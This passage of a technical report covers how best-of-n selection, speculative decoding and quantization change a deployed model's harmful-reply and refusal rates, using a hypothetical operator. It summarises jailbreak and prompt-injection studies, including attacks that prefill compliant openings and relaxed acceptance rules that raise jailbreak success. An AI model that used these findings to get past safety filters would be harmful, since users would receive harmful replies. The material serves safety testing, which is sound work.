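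The right level of caution for a service may differ between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates how the scores for each prompt are spread near the maximum. If top scores are rare, the method weights replies almost as steeply as soft best-of-n, because a cautious rule would miss the few good candidates. If many replies score near the maximum (a heavy tail, in the paper's terms), it shifts towards the gentler weights of the pessimistic method.

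Hsu and colleagues derive this rule from approximations to an upper bound on the loss, and the exact formula that sets how cautious the method is is a heuristic. In tests with up to 1,024 replies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, the method avoided the drop in true reward that best-of-n shows at large n, and it reached higher true rewards than the pessimistic method. They warn that their estimate becomes noisy below 50 samples. A service that draws four replies would have to base the estimate on the top three scores.

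### Experiments that count harmful replies

Most of these tests measure correct answers or reward. Few experiments count harmful replies under best-of-n, and none of those described here tests Fernhill's setup, which selects replies by an ordinary helpfulness score and has no safety filter.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) come closest in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They study services that discard replies a safety filter rejects, then return the highest-scoring reply that remains. They define safety hacking as returning a reply that passes the filter but is unsafe.

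If 1% of a model's replies are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe reply, the service returns an unsafe reply 4% of the time with four candidates, 15% with 16 and 63% with 100. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which an unsafe reply becomes almost certain with enough candidates, even though the filter and the reward model both have arbitrarily small average errors. The number needed can be large, however. If only 0.1% of replies are unsafe in this way, the rate is 0.4% with four candidates and takes about 3,000 to reach 95%.

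In their language-model experiments, unsafe replies became more frequent as N grew. The researchers separated the probability that at least one unsafe reply passes the filter from the probability that such a reply then outranks every safe candidate. The second probability increased with N and drove the overall rise. The pattern was the same with a different safety filter.

They also combined the filter with pessimistic selection. This limits how much the ranking can favour unsafe replies that pass the filter, but it doesn't remove them. If 1% of the replies that pass are unsafe, even a random choice among them is unsafe 1% of the time. With some reward models, pessimistic selection is also no safer than ordinary selection.

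Selection can also be a defence if the selector judges safety. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAFFRON-1*, attacked Llama 3 8B by writing a compliant opening for each reply, which the model had to continue. A small safety classifier then chose among the continuations. At a similar computing budget, attacks succeeded about 50% of the time with best-of-n, 70% with beam search and 80% with Monte Carlo tree search. The last two methods extend partial replies step by step and call the classifier much more often, which leaves less computation for generating candidates.

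These rates are rough, since the reported figures are multiples of 1/32, which suggests a test set of 32 prompts, and replies were limited to 32 tokens. They fit the p^n floor, because a classifier often has no safe reply to choose when nearly every candidate is harmful. Both this classifier and the rule Pathmanathan and Huang used to select among eight replies were designed for safety, so neither result shows that best-of-n makes a service safer when the selector rewards helpfulness.

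### Training a model for the selection step

Ordinary alignment training improves single replies, even if the service will later choose among several. Balashankar and colleagues' method, InfAlign, trains for the policy after selection instead. It maximizes

W(T(π), T(π_ref)) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where T is the selection procedure and W is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the first policy's reply beats the second's. They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning with a suitably transformed reward solves this problem.

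The practical version draws 100 replies per training prompt from the reference model, converts each reward into a percentile u among those replies, transforms the percentile to suit the procedure, and runs standard training on the result. For best-of-4, a good transformation is e^(10u). The top reply gets a transformed reward of about 22,000 and the median reply about 150, so training concentrates on the replies that selection is likely to return.

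When the trained models and the reference model both used best-of-4, the trained models' win rates over the reference model were up to 3% higher than those of the best competing method on a helpfulness task and up to 8% higher on summarization. A larger language model judged the comparisons and agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time.

The theoretical guarantee covers the trained model together with a particular selection procedure, with a particular n and success defined by the same reward that guides the selection. If Fernhill trained for best-of-4 and later changed the scoring model, the guarantee would no longer apply. The guarantee also concerns win rates, so a model could win more comparisons while giving more harmful replies on a small set of prompts.

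Switching the selection step off could be worse. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, found that models trained for best-of-n learn to mix their best replies with more varied ones. This works when a selector discards the failures, but without a selector, users receive some of them. A safety test of the service with selection on therefore doesn't cover the same model with selection off, for example when an operator disables it during busy hours.

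### Users who retry

A user who presses "regenerate" also gets several replies, but sees all of them, including any bad ones. That user's risk is the chance that at least one of k replies fails, 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is only an upper bound when an operator selects one reply to show. Users face the same risk when a service displays several candidates and asks them to choose.

Both kinds of repetition can occur together. If the service returns a harmful reply with probability q after selection, ten requests produce at least one harmful reply with probability 1 − (1 − q)^10. The table shows this for a service that uses best-of-4.

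| Chance of any harmful reply in ten requests | p = 0.1% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1.0% | 97% |
| Selector always prefers safe replies | practically 0% | 7.8% |
| Selector always prefers harmful replies | 3.9% | over 99.99% |

A good selector protects even against persistent users, as long as the model usually refuses. But if each sample has a 90% chance of being harmful (p = 90%), even the best possible selector returns a harmful reply 66% of the time, and a user who sends the prompt ten times will almost certainly get at least one.

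Balashankar and colleagues also train for this user, whom they model as someone who keeps the worst of n replies. The transformation −e^(−10u) penalizes replies near the bottom of the range and barely distinguishes among the rest. On a harmlessness task, it raised the worst-of-n win rate by up to 5% over the best competing method. The win rate again measures preferences, not the number of harmful replies.

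Suppose Fernhill accepts at most a 5% chance that ten requests for the same harmful thing produce at least one harmful reply. The harmful-reply rate after selection then has to be 0.51% or lower on that prompt. If Fernhill knows nothing about its selector, it has to assume that the selector picks a harmful reply whenever one of the four candidates is harmful. Any of the 40 replies drawn could then cause a failure, so the single-reply rate has to be 0.13% or lower. Labelling all four candidates during a test, not only the winner, would show how close the selector comes to this worst case, in which selection makes the harmful-reply rate about four times the single-reply rate.

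## Speculative decoding and numerical differences in serving

Fernhill's remaining change, the draft model, is the only one on its list that a proof covers. A large model normally runs once per token. When it serves a single request, it spends most of each run reading weights from memory. Checking several tokens proposed by the draft model in one run therefore takes hardly longer than producing one token, so the service saves time whenever the draft model predicts well.

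### The acceptance rule

Let p(x) be the target's probability for a proposed token x, and q(x) the draft's. The engine accepts the token with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

If speculative decoding rejects a draft token, it discards the draft tokens that follow and samples a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p − q), so the replacement is always a token that the draft model gives a lower probability than the target model does. If it accepts every draft token, it samples one more from the target model's distribution.

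Suppose the first token decides whether the model refuses. The target refuses with probability 0.9 and the draft with probability 0.2.

| Draft proposes | How often | Engine accepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 20% | Always, since 0.9/0.2 is above 1 | 20% refusals |
| Compliance | 80% | 12.5% of the time, since 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 | 10% compliance, 70% rejected |

Refusal is the only option that the draft makes less likely than the target does, so every rejected proposal is replaced by a refusal. The service refuses 20% + 70% = 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, the same as the target.

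The same argument works for any vocabulary, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, show in a short proof. The draft proposes x and the engine accepts it with probability q · min(1, p/q), which is min(p, q). The total probability of a rejection is the sum of max(0, q − p) over all tokens. This equals the sum of max(0, p − q), because p and q each add up to 1. Replacements therefore add exactly max(0, p − q) to each token, and

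min(p, q) + max(0, p − q) = p.

Each token then follows the target model's distribution given the text before it, so the whole reply follows the target model's distribution too. A badly chosen draft model slows generation but doesn't change that distribution. In the example, the engine accepts 30% of the proposals, which is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models' distributions.

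The proof assumes exact arithmetic and the strict rule above. It also assumes that p is the distribution the service would sample from without a draft, after temperature and cut-offs, and that q is the distribution the draft sampled from. If the draft always proposes its top token, "Sure", but the engine still divides by 0.8, the engine accepts "Sure" 12.5% of the time, and the compliance rate rises from 10% to 12.5%.

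### A safety test at temperature zero

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, June 2026) tested whether a draft model can affect safety under greedy decoding. The main experiment used vLLM and three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models, with target models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. It produced 16,783 samples from 953 prompts, which included harmful requests, jailbreaks, and questions about bias, truthfulness and general knowledge.

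With the strict rule, 2,592 of 2,859 replies (90.66%) matched the target's own reply byte for byte. A pattern-matching classifier assigned a different safety label to 10 of the 267 replies that differed. AdvBench refusal rates stayed at 79%, 97% and 98% for the three pairs.

Kadadekar also trained a draft to prefer harmful replies. On its own, this draft refused 2% of AdvBench requests, compared with 93% for the ordinary draft. Paired with the same unmodified target, the two drafts gave identical outputs on all 4,006 samples. This follows from the theorem, because under greedy decoding the strict rule keeps a draft token only if it is the target's top choice. The test is still useful for checking that vLLM has no bug that lets the draft's preferences affect the output.

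Kadadekar tested no sampling temperatures, so the study doesn't cover Fernhill's service, which samples at temperature 0.7. It also doesn't cover tree-based methods, in which the draft model proposes several branching continuations. In a larger run, a 70-billion-parameter model with a draft model refused 83.9% of AdvBench requests, but Kadadekar never ran it without the draft model for comparison. Kadadekar also set the cut-off for a negligible difference after seeing the data. This matters less than the sample size, because the largest difference in AdvBench refusals was only a quarter of the cut-off. For a single pair of models, the study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 7 to 8 percentage points.

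A second arm of the experiment was meant to test a looser acceptance rule, "typical acceptance", through vLLM's "probabilistic" setting. According to a proposed software fix by bedeks (2026), a vLLM contributor, that setting compares the target model's probabilities with the draft model's, as the standard rule does. The second arm therefore probably tested another exact rule, and its null result is weak evidence about looser ones.

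### Why text changes even without a draft model

Rounding explains the 267 changed replies. Checking several tokens at once uses matrices of a different shape than producing one token does. *Vosti* (2026) explains that the order in which GPU routines, called kernels, add numbers depends on these shapes, and that a different order changes the rounding and so gives slightly different token scores.

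A service without a draft model has the same problem, because the size of each batch of requests depends on how busy the service is. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), identified this as the main reason the same prompt gets different replies, on CPUs as well as GPUs. Engines also split long prompts into chunks and reuse cached text, which changes the tensor shapes too. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some parts of the network, and other users' requests can affect which parts, according to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on auditing providers.

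The number format can also affect which token the engine picks. Both fp16 and bf16 use 16 bits, but bf16 covers a wider range with less precision. If the two leading tokens score 20.05 and 20.00, fp16 stores them as different numbers, while bf16 rounds both to 20, and the engine has to break the tie arbitrarily.

Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of traffic by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another serving program, adopted them. But in a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed deterministic output forced the whole batch onto these kernels, which cut throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) presents an alternative that pads every batch to the same size, so the ordinary kernels always run on the same shapes.

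These methods make a greedy safety test repeatable, but they don't by themselves make it match the service. *LLM-42* suggests that operators use deterministic inference mostly for debugging and verification. A test run on batch-invariant kernels therefore measures a slightly different policy from the one served on ordinary kernels.

### Changed text and unchanged rates

A small rounding difference can change a greedy reply only where two tokens are nearly tied. *SpecPilot* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy replies with and without a draft model. Where two replies first diverged, the log-probabilities of the two tokens differed by at most 0.232 nats, so one token was at most 1.26 times as probable as the other. If a reply's first token is a choice between refusing and complying, a flip within that gap is possible only on prompts that the model refuses about 44–56% of the time.

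Near-ties between synonyms are much more common, and a single flip can change the rest of the text. If each token has a 0.1% chance of flipping, 39% of 500-token replies will differ somewhere, even if every refusal remains a refusal.

Kadadekar's comparison of number formats fits this explanation. Switching from fp16 to bf16 changed 47–64% of the replies, depending on the model. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 36–53%, which is the share that stayed identical.) Kadadekar inspected 600 of the changed replies by hand and found mostly synonyms and similar rewordings. None had crossed the refusal classifier's boundary.

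The safety rates changed by at most 2.7 percentage points. Kadadekar reports that all nine comparisons passed an equivalence test, which is meant to show that a difference is smaller than a fixed margin, here 3 points. That result is hard to accept for the largest change, because distinguishing 2.7 points from 3 would take thousands of prompts and the study had only 120 jailbreak prompts. The data don't rule out a true change somewhat above 3 points.

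A single token choice is less sensitive to rounding under sampling than under greedy decoding. If rounding changes the gap between two tokens' scores by δ, the probability of choosing either one changes by at most δ/(4T) at temperature T. For δ = 0.05 and T = 0.7, the change is at most 1.8 percentage points, whereas under greedy decoding the same error can reverse the choice.

Fernhill should still not assume that every engine change is harmless, because Pape and colleagues found that jailbreak vulnerability differed between engines.

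### Relaxed acceptance

Services that relax the strict rule to gain speed sample from a different distribution. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) derives this distribution for several common relaxed rules. The table applies three of these rules to the earlier example.

| Acceptance rule | Refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 10% |
| Lenient: double the ratio p/q | 80% | 20% |
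| Interpolated: aim for an equal mixture of both models | 55% | 45% |
| Truncation-based: accept any token at least a tenth as probable as the target's top token | 20% | 80% |

Under the truncation-based rule, the engine accepts whatever the draft model proposes, because compliance has a probability of 0.1 under the target, just above the cut-off of 0.09. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.12 would raise the cut-off to 0.108, and the service would always refuse. A change that looks like a minor speed adjustment can therefore reduce the compliance rate on a prompt from 80% to zero.

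The lenient rule is easier to control because it can at most double any token's probability. But this limit applies to each token separately, so it gives no useful bound for a reply of 500 tokens.

Some serving software includes relaxed acceptance rules. NVIDIA's *Pushing Latency Boundaries* describes one for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. While the model is thinking, the engine accepts any draft token that is among the target's most probable tokens and whose probability is within a set distance of the top token's. It returns to the strict rule for the answer. Modular's *SpeculativeConfig* lists a similar option, which is off by default and has a default distance of 0.6. At that setting, if the target would take one line of reasoning 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, the engine accepts whichever one the draft model proposes. The answer still follows the target's distribution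 given the reasoning, but the relaxed rule may have changed the reasoning, and therefore whether the model refuses.

Zhang and colleagues measured how relaxed rules affect safety by testing six of them on 200 jailbreak prompts, each at many settings from cautious to aggressive. The targets were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the drafts were much smaller models. Most tests used greedy decoding, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack had succeeded. The paper reports scores relative to the draft and the target, and the table converts these scores into ordinary rates.

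| Generation procedure | Jailbreaks succeed, Qwen | Jailbreaks succeed, Llama | School maths solved, Qwen | School maths solved, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 10.5% | 8.5% | 93.0% | 82.0% |
| Strict rule | 9.2% | 15.9% | 93.0% | 81.0% |
| Relaxed rules, average | 25.8% | 34.3% | 90.1% | 78.5% |
| Relaxed, but strict for the first token | 6.9% | 30.9% | 92.1% | 79.1% |
| Draft alone | 80.5% | 89.5% | 50.0% | 41.0% |

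Relaxed rules lowered mathematics scores by about 3 points, but they more than doubled the success rate of jailbreaks on Qwen and quadrupled it on Llama. The success rate of prompt injections, which are instructions planted to override the intended task, also rose from 18% to 42% for Qwen and from 17% to 36% for Llama. Some of the increase may be noise. The strict rule should have matched Llama's 8.5% but was 7 points higher, so rounding, the judge or the implementation must have affected these figures too.

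The choice of rule made a large difference. For Qwen, jailbreaks succeeded 11.0% of the time with MARS, which accepts only the target's top token or a close second, and 40.9% of the time with SpecCascade, which *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* classes as truncation-based. An easy quality test can miss the problem. In that paper, SpecCascade lost only 0.38 points on school mathematics but 6.67 on competition problems, compared with proper truncated sampling from the target.

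### Why the first tokens matter most

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that explains part of the damage. At each position t in a reply, let d_t be the total variation distance between the relaxed rule's next-token distribution and the target's. Let s_t be the most that the choice of this one token can change the expected outcome, such as the probability of a harmful reply. Then the rate changes by at most

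Σ_t d_t · s_t,

averaged over the texts that the service produces. In the example with the lenient rule, d is 0.1 at the first token and s is 1, so the bound is 10 points, which is exactly the change in the table. Rewordings later in the reply add nothing if they can't affect the outcome. This makes the bound much tighter than one based on the distance between whole replies. Calculating s_t exactly would mean trying every possible token, however, so Zhang and colleagues estimated it by sampling. On the jailbreak and injection tests, both quantities were largest in the first few tokens.

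They therefore propose applying the strict rule at the start of each reply and the relaxed rule afterwards. One strict token was enough for Qwen. Llama needed four, which lowered its average jailbreak success rate to about 8% with almost no loss of speed. In a test of attacks that try to delay the harmful part until after the strict tokens, twelve strict tokens still brought both models close to their targets' own resistance.

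There is less published evidence for sampling. Zhang and colleagues also ran the jailbreak test with Qwen at temperatures 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Applying the strict rule to the first token recovered 24–27% of the difference between draft and target, about as much as under greedy decoding. This suggests that relaxed rules also weaken safety at Fernhill's temperature of 0.7, but the paper doesn't report the attack success rates at these temperatures. If Fernhill's engine offered a relaxed rule, Fernhill would have to treat it as a new policy and test it.

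### Exact for which target?

Speculative decoding reproduces whatever distribution the checking step uses. Fernhill's target is the 4-bit build, so adding speculative decoding preserves that build's behaviour, including any loss of refusals caused by quantizing the 16-bit model.

An engine can also check tokens at a lower precision than the operator expects. SpecPilot, a system in which AI agents look for ways to speed up speculative decoding, includes a quick check with 8-bit weights that matches the full-precision model's top token at 98.7% of positions. If this check alone determined which tokens to accept, about six or seven tokens in a 500-token reply would differ from the full-precision choice, and some of them wouldn't be near-ties. SpecPilot uses the quick check only to improve the draft, then uses a full-precision run to determine which tokens to accept.

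Some methods change the target on purpose. Contrastive decoding favours tokens that a strong "expert" model rates higher than a weak "amateur" does, with probabilities proportional to

expert^(1+α) / amateur^α.

*Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) speeds up contrastive decoding with a draft model and preserves the combined distribution exactly. That distribution can be less safe than the expert's, because an amateur that refuses more often than the expert makes the combination refuse less often than the expert alone. Suppose the expert refuses 90% of the time, the amateur refuses 99% of the time, and α is 0.5. The odds of refusal are then 9^1.5/√99, or about 2.7 to 1, so the service refuses only 73% of the time.

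Other mixtures aim to improve safety. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) uses a small model with extra safety training both to draft tokens and to influence the final probabilities. The method tracks how often the combined distribution accepts the small model's tokens. Low agreement suggests a harmful request, so the method gives the small model's preferred tokens more weight. The service may well be safer than the large model alone, but tests of the large model don't cover it.

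### Finding a faulty implementation

Even when the algorithm is exact, the software may contain errors that a normal quality test can't detect. Li and colleagues had particular reason to worry about this, because an AI agent rewarded for speed might find a shortcut that subtly changes the output. To see whether they would notice, they added a fault to their own system. After the first 2,048 tokens of a reply, the fault raised the score of every seventh token in the vocabulary by 2, which multiplies that token's odds by about 7.4.

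On Qwen3.8-27B, the faulty system's accuracy fell by 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to +0.3. Since the interval includes zero, an accuracy check would not have detected the fault.

Their alternative, token forcing, feeds each finished reply back through the target model and checks whether every token was the model's most probable token at that position. Rounding normally causes some mismatches, so they compared the mismatch rate with that of the unmodified serving software.

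| Model | Original software | Correct new system | Faulty system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.72% | 0.73% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.53% | 0.52% | 2.4% |

The test rejects a system if its mismatch rate is more than 0.5 points above the original's, with 95% confidence, or if it produces too many mismatches that aren't near-ties. It accepted both correct systems and rejected both faulty ones.

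A refusal test would have missed this fault even more easily than the accuracy check did. Several of the safety studies described earlier stop each reply after 128 tokens, long before the fault begins. Fernhill's limit of 1,024 tokens is also too short to reach it.

Token forcing only works with greedy decoding, because a service that samples often picks a token other than the top one. It can't show whether Fernhill's engine calculates the ratio p/q correctly at temperature 0.7. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* page lists a separate test for this, which checks that the frequencies of sampled tokens converge to the target's distribution. Fernhill could run a similar test on a few prompts by sampling the first token thousands of times with the draft model and thousands of times without it, then comparing the frequencies.

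## Testing the deployed policy against the evaluated one

Comparing token frequencies can show that Fernhill's draft model works as intended. It can't show what the 4-bit build, the temperature and the selection step do to the harm rate. To find that out, Fernhill has to send the same prompts to both policies and compare the replies, in five steps:

1. Before seeing any results, define a harmful reply, choose the prompts and set the largest tolerable shift.
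2. Run the evaluated policy and the deployed policy on the same prompts.
3. Run a comparison build that should behave like the evaluated policy.
4. Label the replies blind, without knowing which policy wrote them.
5. Report the shift, the churn and a confidence interval for the shift.

The comparison build shows how many labels change for no important reason. Kaya used 8-bit builds for this, but a rerun also works. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budathoki and colleagues (2026) reran Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 benchmark questions with the same command, and 1.3% of the scores changed. Switching the engine, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU changed 2.4–2.8% of the scores. None of these changes lowered accuracy significantly.

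A service that samples its replies has more churn even when the weights stay the same. Kaya sampled twice from the same original weights, on requests where the reply had already begun to comply, and the judge's labels differed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. Between the original and the 4-bit build, the labels differed on 18.1% and 19.4%, so sampling alone could account for most of that churn.

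### Counting the prompts that changed

The next table sorts the 400 jailbreak prompts on which Kaya compared Llama-3.2-3B with its 4-bit build.

| | 4-bit build complies | 4-bit build doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|
| Original complies | 126 | 54 |
| Original doesn't comply | 13 | 207 |

The churn is (54 + 13)/400, or 16.8%, and the shift is (13 − 54)/400, or −10.3 points. McNemar's test uses only the 67 prompts whose label changed. If there were no true shift, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The p-value is the probability of then getting a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13, which is about one in two million.

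Using the same prompts for both policies makes the test more sensitive. When there is no true shift, the standard error of the measured shift is

√(churn / n),

where n is the number of prompts. Here that is about 2 points. Treating the two sets of replies as if they came from different prompts would give 3.4 points and could hide a real change.

Modifications to a model can change a similar share of scores but affect accuracy differently. In Kübler and colleagues' tests, an 8-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B changed 8.7% of the scores without changing accuracy. Rounding the cache and the attention calculations to 8 bits changed 9.0% of the scores and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, a drop far too large to be chance with so many questions.

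An overall test can also miss a rise in one category of harm. Kübler and colleagues therefore add a test that picks the category with the largest drop in score, relative to its standard error, and simulates how large the largest such drop would be by chance.

### Showing that two rates are close

A small test can easily miss a real difference. Suppose that, on a test of 100 prompts, a new policy fulfils five harmful requests that the old one refused and refuses one that the old one fulfilled. The harm rate has risen by 4 percentage points, but the p-value is 0.22, so most researchers would report no significant difference.

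An equivalence test requires evidence that the policies are alike. The evaluator fixes a margin in advance and concludes that the rates are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the shift lies inside it. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most about 5%. Kaya used a margin of 5 points. In one test of Llama-3.2-3B, the judge's labels gave a shift of 0.0 points with an interval from −3.0 to 3.0, which shows equivalence. Kaya's hand labels, which covered fewer replies, gave a shift of 0.7 points. Neither shift was statistically significant, but the interval for the hand labels ran from −9.1 to 10.7, too wide to show equivalence.

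The number of prompts follows from the standard error. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the measured shift. If the true shift is zero, the measured shift falls within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence, the margin therefore has to be at least 2.927 standard errors wide, which gives

n = 2.927² · churn / margin².

| Churn | Margin ±5 points | Margin ±3 points | Margin ±1 point |
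|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 170 | 480 | 4,300 |
| 10% | 340 | 950 | 8,600 |
| 20% | 690 | 1,900 | 17,100 |

These numbers hold only if the two policies have exactly the same rate. With 10% churn and a 3-point margin, an evaluator needs about 2,700 prompts instead of 950 if the deployed policy is 1.5 points worse.

If several prompts are rewordings of one request, their labels tend to change together, so the formula overstates the test's precision. Kaya handled this on SORRY-Bench by computing the intervals over the benchmark's 120 underlying questions.

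### More prompts or more replies

An evaluator with a fixed budget can test more prompts or draw more replies to each. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of error: the model may reply differently to the same prompt, and another set of prompts might have been easier or harder. With n prompts and k replies to each, the variance of the average is

(B + W/k) / n,

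where W is the average variance between replies to one prompt and B is the variance between the prompts' own compliance rates. More replies reduce only the W part.

If a model complies 70% of the time on 10% of prompts, 5% of the time on another 20%, and never on the rest, the standard error of its measured compliance rate is 1.4 percentage points with one reply to each of 400 prompts. Sampling ten replies to each prompt reduces the standard error to 1.1 points. Spreading the same 4,000 replies over 4,000 prompts reduces it to 0.4 points.

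Extra replies help more in a paired comparison. If two policies have nearly the same compliance rate on each prompt, the differences between prompts cancel, leaving mostly sampling noise. Wang found this pattern across many pairs of models. On a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging replies as well lowers it to 2–4.

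Repeated replies to the test prompts still can't show how the policies behave on other prompts. NIST's *New Report*, an introduction to a 2026 publication by the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Fernhill needs to measure accuracy on all similar questions, because tenants will write their own prompts.

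One reply is often too few to classify a prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.7, Larsen found that a single reply's label matched the majority label of five replies 92.8% of the time, and the majority label of three replies matched it 96.0%. Both figures are somewhat too high because the smaller samples were drawn from the same five replies they were compared with. One reply per prompt is enough to estimate an average rate across many prompts.

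Evaluators can also save work by dropping prompts whose scores don't vary between runs. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and removed those with the same score every time. This almost halved the set and kept 2,116 of the 2,472 questions whose scores changed in a 4-bit build. The shortcut is risky for safety tests because the other 356 had seemed stable, and evaluators most need to see unexpected failures on prompts the model had consistently refused.

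### Rare harms

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 3,000 trials, the limit is about 0.1%. At that rate, a service would fail about 1,000 times in a million similar requests.

Ten replies to each of 300 prompts don't count as 3,000 independent trials. Suppose a service always fulfils one kind of harmful request, which makes up one in 200 of all the requests it receives. A random sample of 300 prompts has a 22% chance of including no requests of that kind, however many replies the evaluator draws for each prompt. With 3,000 prompts, the chance is close to zero.

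Models also occasionally comply with many harmful requests that they usually refuse. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks to five chat models, 10,000 times each at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy reply to 1.6% of the requests and at least one harmful sampled reply to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Judge errors may inflate the sampled figures. A judge that wrongly flags an average of one safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to about 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful reply.

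Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by pushing its activations towards compliance, sampled from that version, and weighted each harmful reply by

(probability under the original) / (probability under the unsafe version).

If the unsafe version replies harmfully 10% of the time and these replies have an average weight of 0.001, the original's harm rate is about 0.01%. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires access to the model's parameters, which Fernhill has.

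The weights can be misleading if the unsafe version rarely writes some harmful reply that the original does write. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and notes that a few huge weights can then dominate the estimate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically shift sampling towards unfinished replies that look likely to become harmful. A method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks the event into levels and multiplies the chances of getting from each level to the next. For example, five levels with a one-in-ten chance each would give an overall chance of one in 100,000.

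A precise estimate for one prompt may not hold for a reworded version. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests without trying to get past refusals. Rephrasing one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Phi-4's estimated harm rate from about one in a million to 19%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how likely the worst prompt a service receives is to produce a harmful behaviour. They estimate this probability for each test prompt, fit a trend to the ten highest, and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. In this trend, the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls as a power law in the number of prompts. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of e⁻⁸ (0.03%) and the worst in 1,000 has e⁻⁴ (1.8%), the exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is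 e⁻² (14%) for 10,000 prompts and e⁻¹ (37%) for 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast misuse risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful reply. The forecasts also assume that users send the same kinds of prompts as the evaluator did, and the experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluation. Fernhill could use such forecasts as a warning of trouble, but not to certify that a rare harm is absent.

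### Judges, short replies and needless refusals

When harm is rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose a judge detects 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If the true harm rate is 2%, the judge reports about 3.6%, and more than half of the replies it flags are safe. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample, estimating both error rates from it, and correcting the result:

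true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

The correction can make a comparison less accurate if the judge's error rates differ between the two policies. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 2% on the evaluated policy's replies and 4% on the deployed policy's. If both policies have a true harm rate of 2%, the measured rates are 3.6% and 5.5%. An evaluator who uses the 2% false-alarm rate to correct both gets 2.0% and 4.5%, so the correction increases a false difference from about 2 points to 2.5.

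Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case of this kind in real data. On a set of biology questions, using the same error rates for both models made the better one look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler advises estimating the error rates separately for each model. The denominator in the formula also has to be well above zero, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error.

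The choice of judge can affect the measured result as much as the change being tested. In Larsen's study, two judges labelled the same 35,005 replies and agreed on 89.1% of them. One judge labelled 5.6% of the replies as full compliance, and the other labelled 8.3%.

Human labelling is most useful where the judge's labels differ between policies. Kaya labelled every pair of replies with differing labels, plus 25 random pairs in which the judge had called both replies harmful and 25 in which it had called neither harmful. Kaya saw the two replies in random order and was not told which model wrote each. For Qwen2.5-3B, each sampled pair that the judge had called harmless in both policies represented about 16 prompts, so a few judge errors among those pairs made the final interval wide.

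Kaya's labels also show how much the limit on reply length matters. The judge marked 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful, while 38.3% were harmful according to Kaya's labels. The judge and the labels disagreed on 27.9% of the replies that reached the limit and 12.9% of those that ended earlier. Verma recommends raising the limit until almost no replies reach it and reporting the share that still do. This is especially important for models that reason before they answer. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B used all 256 tokens it was allowed on reasoning and never reached an answer, so a judge that read only the answers would have found nothing harmful.

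The test also needs harmless prompts, because needless refusals can become more or less common. On harmless requests written like jailbreaks, Kaya's 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B refused more often than the original model, but the 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B refused less often, at 12.4% compared with 21.0% for the original.

### Why the changes have to be tested together

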